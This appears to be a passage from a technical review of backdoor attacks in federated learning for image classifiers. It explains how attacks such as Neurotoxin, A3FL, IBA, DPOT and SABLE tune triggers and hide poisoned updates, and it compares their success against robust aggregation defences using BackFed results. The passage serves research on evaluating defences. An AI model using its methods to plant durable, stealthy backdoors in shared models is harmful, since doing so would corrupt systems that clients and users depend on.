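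Feng and colleagues' own attack, SADBA, makes such a test possible because it shares the combinations evenly among however many clients the attacker has. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, SADBA with four fragments had a success rate of 49.08% after 50 rounds, compared with 30.83% for FCBA. But SADBA also changes where the trigger goes, which pictures carry it and how the malicious clients train, so the sharing of fragments may not be the only reason for the higher rate.

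### Weights that honest training leaves alone

A backdoor fades because it depends on weights that the main task also uses, and honest clients keep adjusting those weights to fit their own images. Liu and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an old one.

They illustrated the process with 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures of the digit 3. Just after a DBA attack, the model's internal representations of the two groups were clearly separate. As honest training continued, the representations merged, and the model increasingly treated a triggered 3 as an ordinary 3. After an FCBA attack, the representations stayed separate for longer.

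Neurotoxin, an attack from 2022, tries to keep the backdoor out of the shared weights. According to *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a paper on defences, the malicious clients change only the weights with the smallest gradients, which other clients are less likely to overwrite. In that paper's tests, the attackers avoided only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients.

Suppose honest training moves one weight by about 0.2 per round and another by 0.001. If the backdoor depends on a shift of 0.1 in the first weight, a single round may wipe it out. The same shift in the second weight would take 100 rounds to undo, even if every honest change went against it. The method works only as long as honest training barely moves the same weights, and that could change if the clients or their data do.

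Neurotoxin restricts the attacker's update but does not specify the trigger, so it sets no requirements for image size, trigger position or number of labels. An attacker could in principle use it on a detector, though it requires model poisoning.

### Tuning the trigger against a hostile copy

A model with no backdoor does not associate a white square with the target class, so malicious clients have to train that link from scratch. A tuned trigger leaves them less to train because it already pushes the model toward the target class. To make one, the attacker holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the trigger's pixels in small steps, much as with an adversarial patch, to make the model more likely to choose the target class.

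The attacker tunes the trigger on one model but needs it to work on another. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier attacks, with fixed or tuned triggers, succeeded almost every time on the malicious client's own model but much less often on the shared model after averaging. One of them, F3BA, succeeded less than 20% of the time on the shared model in the first few rounds of the attack.

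A3FL tries to prepare the trigger for changes in the shared model. The attacker can't know what the honest clients will send, so he prepares for something worse. He makes a copy of the shared model and trains it to give triggered pictures their correct labels, as a server might do if it had discovered the trigger. He then looks for the pattern that makes this sum as small as possible:

loss of the shared model on triggered images with the target label + λ × loss of the hostile copy on the same images with the target label

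The number λ sets how much the hostile copy counts. The attacker alternates between adjusting the pattern to fool both models and training the copy to resist the new pattern. A trigger that survives an attempt to remove it should also survive honest clients' ordinary training, which isn't aimed at it.

In the main experiments, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round, and the malicious clients attacked only between rounds 1,900 and 2,000. To measure durability, Zhang, Jia and colleagues continued training on CIFAR-10 for another 1,000 rounds without attacks. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack until the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%.

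With five malicious clients and norm clipping, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% at the end, so its lifespan was more than 1,000 rounds, while the success rates of DBA, Neurotoxin and two other tuned triggers soon fell below 50%. With only one malicious client, A3FL reached 99.75% during the attack and none of the others exceeded 13.9%. Dao and colleagues later found errors in the evaluations of A3FL and Neurotoxin, so the size of these margins is uncertain.

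It is also unclear whether the hostile copy explains A3FL's success. When λ is zero, the second term disappears and the attacker tunes the trigger to the current shared model alone. Zhang, Jia and colleagues varied the setting that controls λ from 0 to 1, and under norm clipping the success rate changed by no more than half a percentage point. They take this as evidence that the attack is not sensitive to the setting. It also suggests that the hostile copy adds very little, at least while the attack is running. The comparison did not cover lifespans, so the copy might still make the backdoor last longer.

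### Noise over the whole picture

IBA, short for irreversible backdoor attack, has no patch at all. In this attack, which also dates from 2023, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *IBA*, used a second neural network, a generator G, to produce faint noise for each picture x:

triggered image = x + G(x), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The noise covers the whole image and differs from image to image. The attacker trains the generator so that his local copy of the model assigns the noisy images to the target class.

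The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious client trains normally and sends unpoisoned updates while the generator learns to fool the local model. Once the generator succeeds about 85% of the time, the client begins to poison the model. In the second phase, the attacker gradually lowers ε from 0.3 to 0.05, which makes the noise harder to see, and periodically retrains the generator as the shared model changes.

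In the first phase, the backdoor trigger is hard to distinguish from an adversarial perturbation, because the noise fools the model most of the time before anyone has poisoned it. Some of the success that remains after the attacker leaves may therefore come from a weakness that the model already had and honest training never removed. However, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of only 9.52% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, about the rate expected by chance. Both results could be right if the baseline used the fainter noise of the second phase. The clearest check would be to apply the final generator to a model that had only honest training.

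The durability figures are high. In this test one IBA client competed with four DBA clients, and DBA could not scale its updates:

| Dataset | Attack | When the attacker left | 250 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IBA | 99.94% | 99.08% |
| MNIST | DBA | 99.70% | 38.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | IBA | 87.51% | 83.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 69.63% | 42.55% |

The IBA client also poisoned only weights that honest training rarely changes, much as Neurotoxin does. The test therefore measures the combined effect of the noise and the choice of weights, and either could account for most of the difference.

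Without this extra step, IBA worked better against some defences than others. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.03% under RFA and 95.11% under norm clipping, but only 27.07% under Krum. On MNIST, RLR, a defence that adjusts the server's learning rate for each weight, reduced IBA's success rate to 12.60%, but clean accuracy fell to 90.91%, compared with 97% or more under the other defences.

### A new trigger every round

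*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) considers a weaker attacker. It assumes that secure hardware runs the training software on every client, so malicious clients can only poison data and cannot use scaling or Neurotoxin.

DPOT, an attack by Zhang, Gong and Reiter, tunes a new trigger to the shared model in every round. The attacker decides how many pixels the trigger may have, and the tuning determines which pixels change and to what values. All the poisoned pictures in a round carry the same trigger. Because the shared model already tends to assign such pictures to the target class, the malicious clients need to change it only slightly. Zhang, Gong and Reiter report that with 5% of clients malicious, DPOT did better against nine defences than three other kinds of trigger, including DBA's fragments and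 A3FL's patch.

They also dispute the reasoning behind A3FL. In their experiments, triggers that the attacker tuned on a local model still worked on the shared model. They add that nobody has shown that a copy trained to unlearn the trigger resembles the next shared model. The small effect of λ in A3FL's own tests supports their argument. In their view, DPOT's triggers do better because their shape and position can vary, whereas A3FL tunes only the pixel values in a fixed square.

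Zhang, Gong and Reiter also argue that a trigger should put the same visible feature into different pictures, since otherwise the model has nothing consistent to associate with the target class. They are criticizing an earlier attack that made small changes to pixels, but the argument applies at least as well to IBA, whose noise differs from picture to picture. IBA's results suggest that a model can learn to respond to such noise anyway, although "trigger" then means something rather different from a white square.

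One of DPOT's main measures is how well each round's trigger works on the next round's model, averaged over all of training. It fairly tests an attacker who can keep supplying new triggers, but it gives little indication of how long any one trigger would keep working after the attacker left.

The changing pattern also fits poorly with one of the paper's own examples. To show that data poisoning is realistic, Zhang, Gong and Reiter describe an attacker who puts stickers on traffic signs that self-driving cars photograph for training. DPOT's pixels change from round to round, which a sticker can't do. They also occupy the same place in every photograph, while a sticker's place in the photograph varies with the position of the car.

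### Small pictures with one label

In all the picture experiments described here, the pictures measured between 28 × 28 and 64 × 64 pixels, and every picture in a dataset had the same size and exactly one label. The attacks differ more in where they put the trigger:

| Attack | Trigger | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DBA and FCBA | Fragments of fixed size and spacing | Same place in every picture |
| SADBA | Fragments of fixed size and spacing | Chosen for each picture |
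| A3FL | Square patch, normally 5 × 5 pixels | Top left corner |
| IBA | Different noise for each picture | Whole picture |
| DPOT | Fixed number of pixels | Chosen each round, then the same in every picture |

A 5 × 5 patch covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 0.003% of a 1,280 × 720 video frame. The attacker could enlarge it, but software often resizes pictures before a detector processes them. Halving a frame's width and height also halves the patch's width and height and any gaps between fragments, and both size and spacing affected DBA's success. A3FL may be less sensitive to such changes. Under norm clipping, its success rate differed by only 1.75 percentage points across patches from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 pixels, though Zhang, Jia and colleagues chose each size before training and did not resize the pictures afterwards.

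A fixed trigger position is convenient when each picture shows one object in the middle, because the corner is then usually background. In a street scene, the top left corner may be sky in one frame and a parked lorry in the next, and the distance from the trigger to any particular car varies. SADBA's position search doesn't solve this, because it selects the place where the trigger makes the whole picture most similar to one of the target class, regardless of which object is there.

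A3FL, IBA and DPOT all tune the trigger to lower a loss that compares one output with one target label. An object detector produces many boxes, so the attacker would first have to decide which boxes the trigger should affect, and whether it should change their class, their position or the confidence that they contain an object.

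## Everyday objects as triggers, and the effect of their colour

An attacker facing a real camera can wear sunglasses as a trigger more easily than he can put a patch in the corner of the camera's picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to find suitable photographs in the dataset for their semantic triggers. SABLE, an attack introduced in *Beyond Corner Patches* in March 2026, instead creates the photographs with MGIE, an image-editing model that follows written instructions.

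The researchers tested SABLE on two classification tasks. In one, the federated model sorts portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by hair colour (black, blond, brown or gray). The attacker adds sunglasses to some portraits and labels them "black". In the other, the model recognises traffic signs from GTSRB. The attacker adds a small blue hat just above some stop signs and labels them as a different sign that regulates priority. Someone could fix such a hat to a real sign, although the experiments used only edited pictures.

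### What SABLE's training objective rewards

Editing gives the attacker matched pairs, in which the same portrait appears with and without sunglasses. The malicious client trains on these pairs along with other images, and tries to make this sum as small as possible:

classification loss + λ₁ × separation loss + λ₂ × distance from the shared model

As in any backdoor attack, the classification loss trains the model to predict the true label on clean images and the target label on triggered ones. Because both images in a pair show the same person, pose and background, the model learns more precisely to link the change of label to the sunglasses, the main difference between them.

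The separation loss concerns the image's features, the numbers that the network's next-to-last layer passes to the final classifier. For each pair, with a margin δ chosen by the attacker:

separation loss = max(0, δ − squared distance between the clean and triggered features)

If δ is 4 and the squared distance is 1, the loss is 3. Once the squared distance reaches 4, the loss is zero, and moving the features further apart doesn't reduce it further. This term only separates the features of the two versions, while the classification loss moves the triggered version towards the target class.

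Liu and colleagues found that a backdoor fades as the features of clean and triggered images merge, so the separation loss might also make a backdoor last longer. The SABLE experiments don't test this, because all clients took part in every round and the researchers measured success over the last ten rounds, while the attack was still running.

The last term is the average squared difference between the client's weights and the shared ones. It is meant to stop the malicious update from standing out, but its effect depends on λ₂. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), a follow-up study using the same attack, set λ₂ to one millionth. With the formula as printed, the weights would typically have to move by 100 each for this term to add 0.01 to the loss, so it can have had almost no influence in that study. The malicious clients also avoided changing weights with large gradients, as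 in Neurotoxin, which may have done more to hide their updates.

### SABLE against robust aggregation

Two of the eight clients were malicious. In the portrait task, each client had 1,000 images, and each malicious client had 300 triggered portraits. In the sign task, each client had 500 images, and each malicious client had 100 triggered stop signs. For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler attack with the same edited pictures but without the separation and distance terms. They did not scale up its updates, so it was closer to ordinary data poisoning than to model replacement.

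Besides FedAvg and Multi-Krum, the servers used three other rules. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. FLAME groups similar updates to find outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. FilterFL tries to filter out backdoors without using any clean data. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Server's rule | Portraits, simpler attack | Portraits, SABLE | Signs, simpler attack | Signs, SABLE |
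|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

SABLE's advantage was largest under Multi-Krum and, for portraits, under FilterFL. On portraits it did slightly better under Multi-Krum than under FedAvg. One possible reason is that Multi-Krum kept four of the eight models, including both malicious ones, which would then have made up half of the average instead of a quarter. Discarding honest clients' models would also help explain why clean accuracy under Multi-Krum was lower with SABLE (79.5%) than with the simpler attack (89.9%).

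FLAME limited both attacks to a success rate of about 60% on portraits but hardly affected them on signs. Part of the difference may come from the networks, since the portrait results in the table used ResNet-18 and the sign results used VGG-16. When the researchers repeated the portrait task with VGG-16, SABLE's success rate under FLAME rose to 80.2%.

A quarter is a large share of clients to be malicious, far above the 1% at which Sun and colleagues' attack began to weaken. In a separate test with ten clients, SABLE's success rate rose steadily as malicious clients increased from one to four. With four, it reached 100% under FedAvg, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

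The table compares two ways of training a backdoor, both using the same sunglasses and hats as triggers. Neither attack used a corner patch, so the comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that testing defences only against corner patches substantially underestimates the threat, though the conclusion may be true. The simpler attack's results under Multi-Krum suggest that a natural-looking trigger is not enough by itself to get past a defence, as the researchers acknowledge.

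### Black and white accessories

"Color Matters" varies the trigger itself. Herath and colleagues again used the four hair colours in CelebA, this time with ten clients, two of them malicious, and 200 rounds of training. Each client had 1,000 images. Each malicious client had 300 portraits with the trigger, the clean originals of those 300, and 400 other clean portraits.

The triggers were masks and sunglasses, each in black and in white. The attacker tried to make the model label either black hair as blond or blond hair as black. For each aim, Herath and colleagues edited the same pool of portraits to add each of the four triggers, so the people and backgrounds stayed the same as far as possible. They ran the tests once with ordinary poisoning and no defence, and once with SABLE against Multi-Krum.

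The table gives the mean success rate and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual results spread around the mean:

| Attack and defence | Object | True → target hair colour | Black trigger | White trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, no defence | Mask | Black → blond | 84.7% ± 11.1 | 91.7% ± 2.1 |
| | Mask | Blond → black | 99.9% ± 0.3 | 91.3% ± 4.2 |
| | Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9% ± 4.4 | 94.1% ± 2.3 |
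| | Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6% ± 1.4 | 93.0% ± 1.1 |
| SABLE, Multi-Krum | Mask | Black → blond | 71.8% ± 35.5 | 86.1% ± 11.1 |
| | Mask | Blond → black | 99.8% ± 0.4 | 95.5% ± 0.8 |
| | Sunglasses | Black → blond | 90.1% ± 2.6 | 96.9% ± 2.2 |
| | Sunglasses | Blond → black | 97.7% ± 1.2 | 94.9% ± 1.2 |

In all eight comparisons, the trigger closer in colour to the target hair did better. Herath and colleagues report a gain of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, but the differences in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3 points.

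The largest gap, for the black mask under Multi-Krum, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 35.5 points. The mean plus one standard deviation exceeds 100%, so the results can't be spread evenly around the mean. The attack probably worked in most runs and failed almost completely in the rest. For example, four runs at 89% and one at 3% would have a mean of 71.8% and a standard deviation of about 34 points. Clean accuracy in this setting was also unstable, at 78.7% ± 12.6.

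Herath and colleagues don't state how many runs each figure is based on. If there were five independent runs, the standard error (typical sampling error) would be about 17 points for the 14.3-point gap and about 5 for the 7-point gap for masks without a defence. So neither mask comparison with blond as the target is good evidence by itself. The undefended sunglasses comparison with blond as the target is also somewhat uncertain, because the ranges within one standard deviation of the two means overlap slightly. These ranges don't overlap in the other five comparisons, and the evidence is clearest for masks with black as the target.

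All eight comparisons favour the colour closer to the target, and this consistency is more persuasive than most of the individual gaps. If colour made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen only once in 256 times. They aren't fully independent, because they share portraits and clients, but chance alone still seems an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear why colour matters. White is closer than black to blond hair, but it is also further from black hair. With only these two hair colours as source and target, the experiment can't show whether colour matters because the trigger resembles the target or because it contrasts with the source. Using brown or gray hair as the target, or a red mask as the trigger, would help separate the two explanations.

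Some of the effect may not come from the backdoor. A hair-colour classifier probably treats pale pixels around the head as a sign of blond hair, so a white mask might cause some errors even in a model trained only on clean data. Herath and colleagues did not report the rate of such errors. Subtracting it from the attack's success rate would show how much the poisoning added.

The task probably matters as well, because hair colour labels are defined by colour, whereas cars and pedestrians come in many colours. There is no obvious reason for a white trigger to make a detector label a pedestrian as a car. A trigger's colour could still affect how well it stands out from a coat or a road, but the CelebA results give little idea of how large that effect would be.

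These results mean that a defender who tests with black sunglasses may miss a backdoor that responds better to white ones. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to identify both the trigger object and its colour, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method included the right trigger among its five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. They worked with a compromised face-recognition network, not a federated hair-colour classifier.

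### Faint triggers in training, stronger ones in use

Even a trigger of fixed colour looks different to a camera in sunlight and in fog. Shokri Kalisa (2023), in *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined a simplified version of this problem. He made triggered images by adding a pattern to the original pixel values:

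triggered image = original image + intensity × pattern

The pattern was either a small square or waves across the whole picture. Attackers normally give the pattern the same intensity in training and in use, but Shokri Kalisa varied the two intensities separately. His standard experiments had one malicious client and ten clients per round.

A backdoor trained on a strong trigger often failed with a weaker one. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained at intensity 100 had a success rate of about 0% when tested at 60 or below. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the success rate was still about 40% at 60, but zero at 20 and 10. The success rate fell less on Tiny ImageNet.

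Training at a lower intensity and testing at a higher one worked much better. On CIFAR-10, backdoors trained at intensities of 10, 20 and 60 all reached 100% when tested at 100. CIFAR-100 was again harder. Training at 60 gave 100%, training at 20 gave about 50%, and training at 10 failed because the model never learned the trigger.

Shokri Kalisa attributes the asymmetry to a small group of neurons that respond more strongly as the trigger gets stronger. Suppose the trigger must add 50 points to the target class's score. If the attacker trains at intensity 100, the model needs to add only 0.5 points per unit of intensity, so a trigger at intensity 20 adds 10 points. If the attacker trains at intensity 10, the model must add 5 points per unit, so a trigger at intensity 100 adds 500. Real networks are more complicated, but Kalisa's measurements fit this account. A small group of neurons had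 very high values after training at 10 and testing at 80, but not after training at 80 and testing at 10.

Training on a faint trigger also made the backdoor last longer in the one durability test, on Fashion-MNIST. After the attack stopped, the success rate stayed above 50% for 173 rounds, compared with 125 for the ordinary attack. However, the fainter trigger made the malicious update more conspicuous. At a training intensity of 3, the cosine distance (a measure of difference in direction) between the malicious update and honest ones was about 0.08 greater than the distance among honest updates. At an intensity of 15, it was only 0.03 greater. The example suggests this is because a fainter trigger requires a larger change in the model's response.

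An attacker who expects bad light might therefore train on a range of faint triggers, as long as the model can still learn them. The thesis supports this only indirectly, because adding numbers to pixels is a poor imitation of a real object. Sunglasses hide the eyes, and a shadow darkens the face as well as the sunglasses. "Color Matters" provides no direct evidence either, since it includes no intermediate shades, such as a white mask that looks gray in shadow.

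### From edited portraits to photographed objects

In both SABLE and "Color Matters", the triggered training and test pictures came from an image editor. Herath and colleagues discarded edits with obvious artefacts, but an editor may leave traces too faint for people to notice. The clean originals lack these traces, so the model could partly learn to recognise edited pictures instead of sunglasses. Running some clean portraits through the editor without adding an accessory would test for this. The problem is less serious for the colour comparison, because the editor produced both the black and the white versions.

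In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with seven real objects as triggers, instead of adding the triggers digitally. They used these pictures to poison three face-recognition models, and the attacks worked. However, the models were trained centrally, so the backdoors did not have to survive averaging with honest clients' updates.

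The trigger's position was critical. Objects near the centre of the face worked better than those at its edge, because the models relied more on central features. In DBA, the trigger faded fastest in the centre of handwritten digits, but the two studies tested different things. Xie and colleagues measured what remained of the trigger's effect after further honest training, while Wenger and colleagues tested models without that training. A mask or a pair of sunglasses may therefore be easy to learn as a trigger and still lose its effect quickly once the attacker leaves.

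CelebA portraits are aligned, so the eyes, and any sunglasses over them, are in nearly the same place in each image. Pedestrians in a street scene appear at many positions, sizes and angles, which makes physical triggers harder to use. BadDet+ and DETOUR, two attacks on detectors, address this difficulty more directly. A small accessory could also fail as a trigger because it covers too few pixels. Sunglasses can cover much of the upper face in a portrait of 224 × 224 pixels, but they would be only three or four pixels high on a pedestrian 120 pixels tall, whose head is about 16 pixels high.

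## BackFed: classifier attacks retested under common conditions

Published success rates for federated backdoors are hard to compare because research teams set up their experiments differently. Dao and colleagues catalogued the differences when they built BackFed, a 2025 test suite. Researchers who split data unevenly among clients have used Dirichlet α values from 0.2 to 0.9. Malicious clients take part once in some experiments, at fixed intervals in others, and in every round of an attack period in still others. The number of attackers, the share of poisoned images, the server's learning rate and the length of local training also vary. Researchers rarely discuss whether the malicious clients share one dataset, although this can change how long a backdoor lasts.

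### Errors in the attack code

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before the network receives them. A real attacker can change only the picture, which the victim's software then normalises. If the software subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and divides by 0.25, black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes +2. A trigger pixel set to 3 after this step would correspond to an original brightness of 1.25, which no picture can contain.

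A3FL's code keeps the values of triggered images between −2 and 2. That range would be right under the normalisation rule in the example. Dao and colleagues call it impossible because they take normalised values to lie between 0 and 1, which is true of software that only scales pixels to that range. They report that A3FL became significantly less effective once they changed the range, but give no figure. It remained one of the strongest attacks in their tests.

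Neurotoxin used the same data for poisoning and testing, so its success rates may partly reflect images that the model had memorised. It also tried only to make the model misclassify one class as one other, whereas most studies try to make it misclassify every class as the target. BackFed doesn't report how much Neurotoxin's results change with separate test images. A mistake in the code for 3DFed, another attack, weakened DeepSight, the defence it was tested against, and made the attack look stealthier than it was.

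In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Dao and colleagues conclude that bugs in several official codebases "artificially inflate" the attacks' reported performance. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) presents a benchmark for federated learning in which the parties hold different information about the same people. It similarly describes the success of current attacks as "not as eye-catching as reported".

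### The common test

BackFed contains 17 defences and 14 attacks, seven based on data poisoning and seven on model poisoning. It includes text tasks, but its only vision task is classification.

For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues divided the training images among 100 clients with an α of 0.5, and the server drew ten clients per round. They first trained the model for 2,000 rounds without attacks, to an accuracy of 74%. The attacker controlled ten clients, each with its own data, and poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each of their training batches. For 300 rounds, these clients attacked whenever the server drew them. Dao and colleagues then trained the model for another 300 rounds without attacks.

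The other main image test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. Each of its 3,550 writers was a client, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker again controlled 10% of the clients, or 355 of them.

In both tests, the attacker did not know how the server combined the updates. Dao and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and measured lifespan with the same 50% threshold as the A3FL experiments.

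### Which triggers worked

Under plain FedAvg, the results were as follows:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, success | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Fragments (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge cases | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

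DBA did worse than a fixed patch with the same number of pixels, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had found. Dao and colleagues attribute this to timing. In Xie and colleagues' repeated attack, the clients holding the four fragments all took part in every round. Under random selection, a CIFAR-10 round has only one malicious client on average, so it usually includes one fragment or none. DBA's success rate and durability improved when Dao and colleagues used conditions like the original ones. But timing may not fully explain the result, because DBA still did better in Xie and colleagues' single-shot test, where the four clients attacked in separate rounds. This was perhaps because the clients scaled their updates and the intervals were short and regular.

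Edge-case attacks worked far better on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues say that these attacks generally outlast fixed patches, which their FEMNIST figures support but their CIFAR-10 figures don't. The CIFAR-10 result is partly due to the 50% threshold used to measure lifespan. The edge-case attack peaked at 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and was below the threshold when the attack period ended, so its lifespan was zero no matter how slowly it faded afterwards.

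Tuned triggers did best on CIFAR-10, but A3FL did worse than the fixed patch on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grayscale images give the attacker less room to tune a pattern. That explanation fits A3FL's results but not IBA's, which were almost as good on FEMNIST as on CIFAR-10.

IBA's success may owe little to poisoning. Dao and colleagues found that its noise fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, far more often than Nguyen and colleagues had reported. Filtering out the malicious updates made no difference either. One filter, BackdoorIndicator, rejected 99.3% of them on CIFAR-10, yet IBA still succeeded 100% of the time. Most likely, the attacker kept tuning the noise against the current shared model until it worked as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which a defence that inspects updates could not stop.

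However, IBA's noise generator can take a long time to train, so a server that stops waiting for slow clients might never receive the update. In the later abstract, Dao and colleagues extend this criticism to most backdoor attacks, because of the training time and computation these attacks need.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Dao and colleagues found that with a higher server learning rate, the fixed-patch backdoor took hold faster but also faded faster after the attack. Suppose one round of local training removes half of a backdoor's effect from each honest client's model. At a server rate of 1, the shared model also loses half in that round. At a rate of 0.1, it loses only 5%, so about half the effect remains after 14 rounds. The researchers recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

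Neurotoxin and Chameleon, another attack designed for durability, worked better when all malicious clients trained on the same dataset. In Neurotoxin, each malicious client avoids changing the weights that matter most for its own data. If the clients' data differ, they avoid different weights, and their combined update is more likely to change weights that honest training will soon overwrite. An attacker who controls many devices could copy one dataset to all of them, but an attacker who can only influence what each device photographs could not.

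Lifespans from different papers therefore mean little without these settings. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a backdoor that still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, and say that conventional ones usually decay after 100 to 200. Their attack trains the model to give triggered images the same internal features as images of the target class. In BackFed, even the fixed patch lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10, but only 48 on FEMNIST. A lifespan of 299 rounds means only that the backdoor still worked when the test ended.

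For the text tasks, Dao and colleagues tested model replacement. Its success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack on both Reddit posts and tweets. The malicious clients in these tests poisoned all of their data and scaled their updates.

### Replacing the average

Several defences replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median of each weight. Trimmed mean and RFA are related methods. These rules limit the effect of large updates but not small ones.

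Suppose nine honest clients change a weight by −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to +0.4, averaging zero. If a malicious client sends +20, the average of all ten updates becomes 2.0, but the median is only 0.05. If it sends +0.2 instead, the average is 0.02, while the median is still 0.05. Compared with averaging, the median nearly removes the effect of the large update but more than doubles the effect of the small one.

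The FEMNIST results show this pattern for trimmed mean and RFA, and also what each defence cost. All columns except the last give attack success rates:

| Server's rule | Patch, repeated attack | Patch, one scaled attack | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.2% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 60.1% | 97.6% | 74.8% |
| Median | 26.4% | 0.7% | 88.5% | 53.7% | 99.8% | 54.1% |
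| Trimmed mean | 85.6% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 99.9% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 99.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Norm clipping | 66.9% | 0.5% | 93.8% | 64.7% | 98.0% | 73.3% |
| FoolsGold | 98.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| RLR | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 27.9% |
| Krum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.5% | 3.4% | 100% | 68.2% |

The accuracies come from separate runs with no attack, in which the server used the rule from the start of training. In the attack tests, the server started from a model already trained with FedAvg and used the rule for a warm-up period before the attack.

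A single scaled attack was the most effective way to plant a patch-triggered backdoor under FedAvg, but every defence except FoolsGold stopped it on FEMNIST. Repeated, unscaled attacks were weaker under FedAvg but much harder to stop. Norm clipping, for example, had almost no effect on them because unscaled updates mostly stay within the clipping bound.

RLR stopped every attack except IBA, but the model's accuracy was 27.9%, which made it hardly usable. RLR reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on the direction of that change. Honest clients with different handwriting may often disagree, in which case RLR would also undo much of what they have learned.

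Trimmed mean and RFA made repeated patch attacks more successful, as on CIFAR-10, where the success rate rose from 58.2% to more than 80%. The example with the median offers one reason, and the server rate may be another. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. If the trimmed-mean and RFA servers applied each round's result in full, their models would both learn and forget the backdoor faster than under FedAvg with a rate of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor did fade faster, with a lifespan of 20 rounds under trimmed mean and 70 under RFA, compared with 263 under FedAvg.

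### Filtering updates and adding noise

Krum seems to offer the best trade-off between protection and accuracy in the table. It stopped the patch and A3FL while lowering accuracy by 6.6 points, but it failed completely against edge cases, so Dao and colleagues' statement that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks is too strong. On CIFAR-10 it also failed to stop the single scaled attack, which had a success rate of 75.8%. They explain that Krum selects the model with the closest neighbours, and the scaled updates were close to one another, though far from the honest ones.

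Krum is an extreme filter because it keeps only one client's model. Other filters try to reject only the malicious updates. Dao and colleagues judged these filters by precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that were rejected. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten clients are malicious on average, so rejecting clients at random would give a precision of about 15%.

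Against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, FLAME detected malicious updates with 4.1% precision and 11.5% recall. These figures imply that it rejected about four of the ten updates in a typical attacked round, nearly all of them honest, which would have raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg.

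BackdoorIndicator had the opposite fault of rejecting too many honest updates. It caught almost all malicious updates in four of the five CIFAR-10 attacks, but only 13% to 14% of the updates it rejected were malicious, about the same share as if the server had rejected every update. In FEMNIST rounds without any attackers, it rejected 99.1% of honest updates. It did reduce A3FL's success on CIFAR-10 to 17.2%, contrary to Dao and colleagues' remark that tuned triggers defeat all such filters. However, a server that rejects nearly every update can learn very little from its clients.

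Multi-Krum had the best precision on CIFAR-10, over 80%, and cut the patch's success rate to 12.2%. However, Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. This also explains why it rejected no honest clients when there was no attack. Even with this information, its precision against the patch on FEMNIST was only 26.3%. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the malicious updates on FEMNIST but was almost useless on CIFAR-10. No filter did well on both datasets, so a good result on one is weak evidence that the filter would work elsewhere.

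Adding noise, as FLAME does to blur any backdoor left after filtering and clipping, can also worsen a model's ordinary performance. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated models that detect network intrusions, reports that noise curbed backdoors only when it also reduced the models' ordinary performance. Defences that give clients different levels of trust reduced a strong backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59% on one of the study's datasets, but the same trigger defeated every defence on another.

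### Hammer and Anvil

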